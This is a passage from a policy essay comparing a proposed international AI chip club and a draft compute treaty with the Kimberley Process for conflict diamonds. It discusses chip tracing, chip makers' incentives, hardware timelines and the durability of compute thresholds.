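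To close this gap, a club would have to control what people do with chips as well as who owns them, which is technically much harder. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 possible mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters on the chip, are also the least mature. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show how many chips a customer used and for how long. These would help in the meantime, though a customer could split the work between several providers.

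Chip controls also have to be tighter, because a leak that nobody in the diamond trade would worry about could defeat a chip agreement. UNITA's war effort depended on its total income, so a ban that stopped most of its diamonds would have largely worked. The figures in the draft treaty imply that 1,600 H100s, worth around US$50 million in 2025, could complete a training run at the forbidden size in about a week. IPIS notes that conflict diamonds now allegedly make up less than 1 percent of the trade. One percent of the world's frontier AI chips is about 200,000, enough for more than a hundred such clusters if each chip matched an H100. However, the draft's limit is deliberately cautious, and one run just above it would probably not be a disaster.

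Chips have identifiers, so they are much easier to trace than diamonds. But tracing them is much less useful, because people can use chips remotely. A Kimberley-style rule on exports would therefore cover only part of the problem.

### Would chip makers gain from a club?

De Beers stood to gain from certification because it would keep other people's diamonds off the market. Nvidia, by contrast, mostly loses customers when buyers are excluded. China provided 9 percent of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal year 2026, according to Mills, and the sales it gives up help Chinese competitors grow. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes the Chip Security Act partly because it fears losing exports.

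By contrast, the companies GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis told congressional leaders in June 2026 that reliable location checks would raise chip sales, because officials would approve exports faster and open more markets. All three develop the tracking technology, as Sputnik notes, so they have a commercial interest in making this argument. Still, a government that can check where chips are has less reason to forbid their sale, and rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes larger export allowances for chips that pass a security certification. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that makers would rather meet one international standard than several national ones.

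Timing may also help. De Beers gave in to campaigners when it was already leaving the open market and UNITA had fewer stones to sell. By May 2026 Nvidia no longer included any data-centre chip sales to China in its quarterly forecast, so it would lose less by accepting a club without China than it would have in 2022. But a permanent club would end any hope Nvidia still had of winning that market back.

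Including China in the club would change chip makers' incentives again. Nvidia could sell there more freely, but the draft treaty would bar everyone from using the chips for the largest training runs and would let the Executive Council cap how many AI chips the world made each year. Chip makers seem unlikely to lobby for such an arrangement.

Chip makers would probably accept tracking if it brought them export licences, and resist anything that shrank the market. De Beers was unusually enthusiastic and spent 2000 persuading its competitors to join, but no chip company has an obvious reason to do the same.

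### Four and a half years

The Kimberley certificates came into force four and a half years after the Security Council banned UNITA's diamonds. Ansari writes that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it would grow roughly 500-fold over the same period, so a limit on computing power that delegates proposed when talks began could be badly out of date by the time they finished.

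By October 2026, the American chip controls had been in place for four years. If the chip countries had kept to the diamond timetable, they would now be about three months from an agreement like the one reached at Interlaken, with most of the text settled. Instead, they have proposals from researchers and, in the United States, a location-checking bill that Congress has been discussing since May 2025.

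The hardware would also take years. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and another four years before enough chips have them. If work began now, enough chips would have them some time between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that chip making may no longer be concentrated by then, and such controls depend on that concentration.

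A chip club could save time in other ways. Fewer governments would have to agree than on diamonds, since Belfield's proposal needs only a handful of producing states to participate actively. Trager and colleagues wanted states to settle the structure of their certification body within six months of a summit. The draft treaty gives members 120 days to declare their large clusters. These timelines are hopes more than forecasts, though, and the nuclear precedent is discouraging. Belfield points out that states took thirteen years after the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded to agree on its model for inspections.

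Kimberley's pace would be too slow for a chip club that waited for perfect hardware, but it might be just fast enough for one that began with a registry and human inspectors and added better chips as they became available. The Kimberley Process began before its certificates were uniform or its statistics reliable, which caused problems later. A chip club would have to take the same risk with more at stake.

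### Would a narrow first definition stick?

Diamond officials still use the 2002 definition of conflict diamonds, and AI rules can go unrevised in the same way. The EU's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. Officials can update that number, but Ansari notes that the act has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

The chip treaty seems designed with this problem in mind. The head of its technical body could lower a training limit or change the list of restricted research immediately if waiting would be dangerous. Only Executive Council members could veto the change, and initially that means two governments rather than 60. The United States has also rewritten its chip rules several times since 2022, which shows that technical definitions can change when one government controls them. The H200 sales show that those definitions can be loosened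 as well as tightened.

Under the draft, however, an emergency change lasts only thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, so the old limit returns if Washington and Beijing disagree. The Kimberley Process has the same default, and a government that prefers the existing text only has to wait. A small change to the wording could reverse this by keeping a tighter limit in place until both powers voted to relax it, though they might be slower to sign such a treaty.

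A first definition would probably stick unless the founding text made it easy to tighten, and even then it could be tightened only so far. As developers learn to do more with less computing power, the rules would have to cover smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more but might miss smaller ones, and the draft treaty already covers sites with as few as 16 H100s.
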